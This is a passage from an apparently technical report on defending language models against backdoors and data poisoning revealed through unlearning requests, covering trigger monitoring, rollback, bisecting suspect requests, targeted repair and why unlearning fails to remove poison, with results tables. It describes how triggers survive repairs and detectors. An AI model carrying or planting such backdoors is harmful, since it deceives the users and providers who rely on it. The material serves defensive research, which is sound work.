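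If the search finds nothing, the provider can still watch for the trigger while the model is in use. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) extracts the main directions of the weight difference between two models and monitors how strongly each prompt activates them. On unlearned models, this recognised questions about the erased topics with up to 95.42 per cent accuracy. According to Khilar, the method also flagged between 56 and 100 per cent of backdoor prompts with at most 1 per cent false alarms, but it can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data. At a 1 per cent rate, a busy service would still have 100,000 false alarms in ten million prompts.

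### Rolling back, rerunning and repairing

If a harmful shift shows up in testing, the quickest response is to roll back to the saved checkpoint. This reverses every effect of the update, including those the provider hasn't found. It also brings back everything that honest requesters wanted removed, so the provider needs to block that material with an output filter in the meantime. If the model's weights are public, anyone who downloaded the bad version will still have it.

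Rolling back the unlearning update after a camouflage attack only hides the trigger again. The poison remains in the model, and the next deletion could expose it. The provider has to find the poisoned records and retrain without them from a point before they entered the data.

In most other cases, the next step is to leave out the suspect request and rerun the update from the checkpoint. A provider that doesn't know which of 64 pooled requests caused the harm can unlearn half of them, test the result, and keep halving the group responsible. Six rounds will identify a single harmful request. This works poorly if an attacker has split the text between several accounts, because each half may then show only a weak effect. Updates made after the bad one must be repeated too, so it is better to test each update before starting the next.

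The suspect requester may still have a lawful claim to deletion, so the provider can unlearn its own stored copy of the records in a separate run, then repeat the comparison.

Targeted repair instead changes the weights of the bad model. It suits a provider that has no clean checkpoint or has built too much on the bad model to discard it, but the damage can be hard to isolate. SAUP's repair step, for example, partly revived the names it was meant to keep forgotten. When Khilar reset all the weights where the method had detected the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, to study triggers that make a model switch language. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switching, while suppressing certain others stopped it. A repair should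 therefore be judged by the model's answers, not by whether a detector still detects the trigger.

Repair is easier when the provider knows the trigger. Bouger and colleagues trained models on text in which an ordinary continuation followed the trigger phrase, and 20 training steps were enough to suppress the trigger. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a trigger for German also disabled one for French. The researchers suggest that developers could plant backdoors and later remove them, hoping to disable an attacker's too. But triggers that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others, with success rates near 100 per cent, so this wouldn't be a dependable defence.

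### Why a second unlearning run is a poor fix

Unlearning may not fully remove poison from a model, even when the provider has found every poisoned example. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods all the poisoned examples and up to 10 per cent of the compute used for the original training, but none removed the poison as completely as retraining did. They tested a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews so that a chosen word made it predict the wrong sentiment. Gradient ascent (GA) helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but did not bring a similar improvement in GPT-2. When the poison was meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy, GA reduced the classifier to random guessing.

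Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Poison moves the weights much further than ordinary examples do, so a short run can't move them back. It also moves them in a direction almost at right angles to the gradients of clean data, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change.

More recent results on larger language models are better but still incomplete. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, fine-tuned models on instruction data, about 10 per cent of which contained triggers followed by irrelevant science-fiction answers. They then assumed that the provider had found only about 40 of the poisoned examples. RapidUn estimates how much each known example influences the others, and gives more weight to those that help remove the poison without harming clean behaviour. The table shows the percentage of times the triggers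 worked, first for triggers used in training and then for new variants.

| Treatment | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 / 46.2 | 62.5 / 26.0 |
| Training on clean examples only | 86.0 / 47.2 | 66.5 / 27.3 |
| GA with a retain loss | 25.3 / 13.2 | 38.4 / 18.6 |
| RapidUn | 15.3 / 9.6 | 22.4 / 11.8 |
| Retraining without the poison | 5.0 / 4.5 | 3.0 / 3.8 |

RapidUn did better than GA, but the original triggers still worked three times as often in Llama, and seven times as often in Mistral, as they did after retraining. On a larger dataset, RapidUn lowered the success rate by only 29 points, while retraining lowered it by 96.7, so the triggers still worked about 70 per cent of the time after RapidUn. RapidUn took about eight minutes on that dataset and retraining took ten hours, both on a single processor. Ten hours is a short time to spend removing a backdoor, so a provider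 that has fine-tuned a model of this size should retrain it.

Training on clean text alone is no substitute, because it left the triggers working slightly more often in this experiment and left them intact in Bouger and colleagues' control experiment.

Retraining, however, requires the provider to find nearly all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that removing 80 per cent of the manipulated examples before retraining wasn't enough, even though those examples made up just 1 per cent of the training data. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights that matter most to the known poisoned examples, removed a simple backdoor when the provider knew only 10 per cent of the poison. Schoepf later reduced the average accuracy lost to this kind of repair from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. But SSD was one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it failed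 against their subtler poison. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that results on image classifiers varied widely with the type of attack.

All of these repairs start from known poisoned examples. If a requester installed the behaviour through gradient matching, the training data contains no such examples, and the provider can write them only after finding the trigger.
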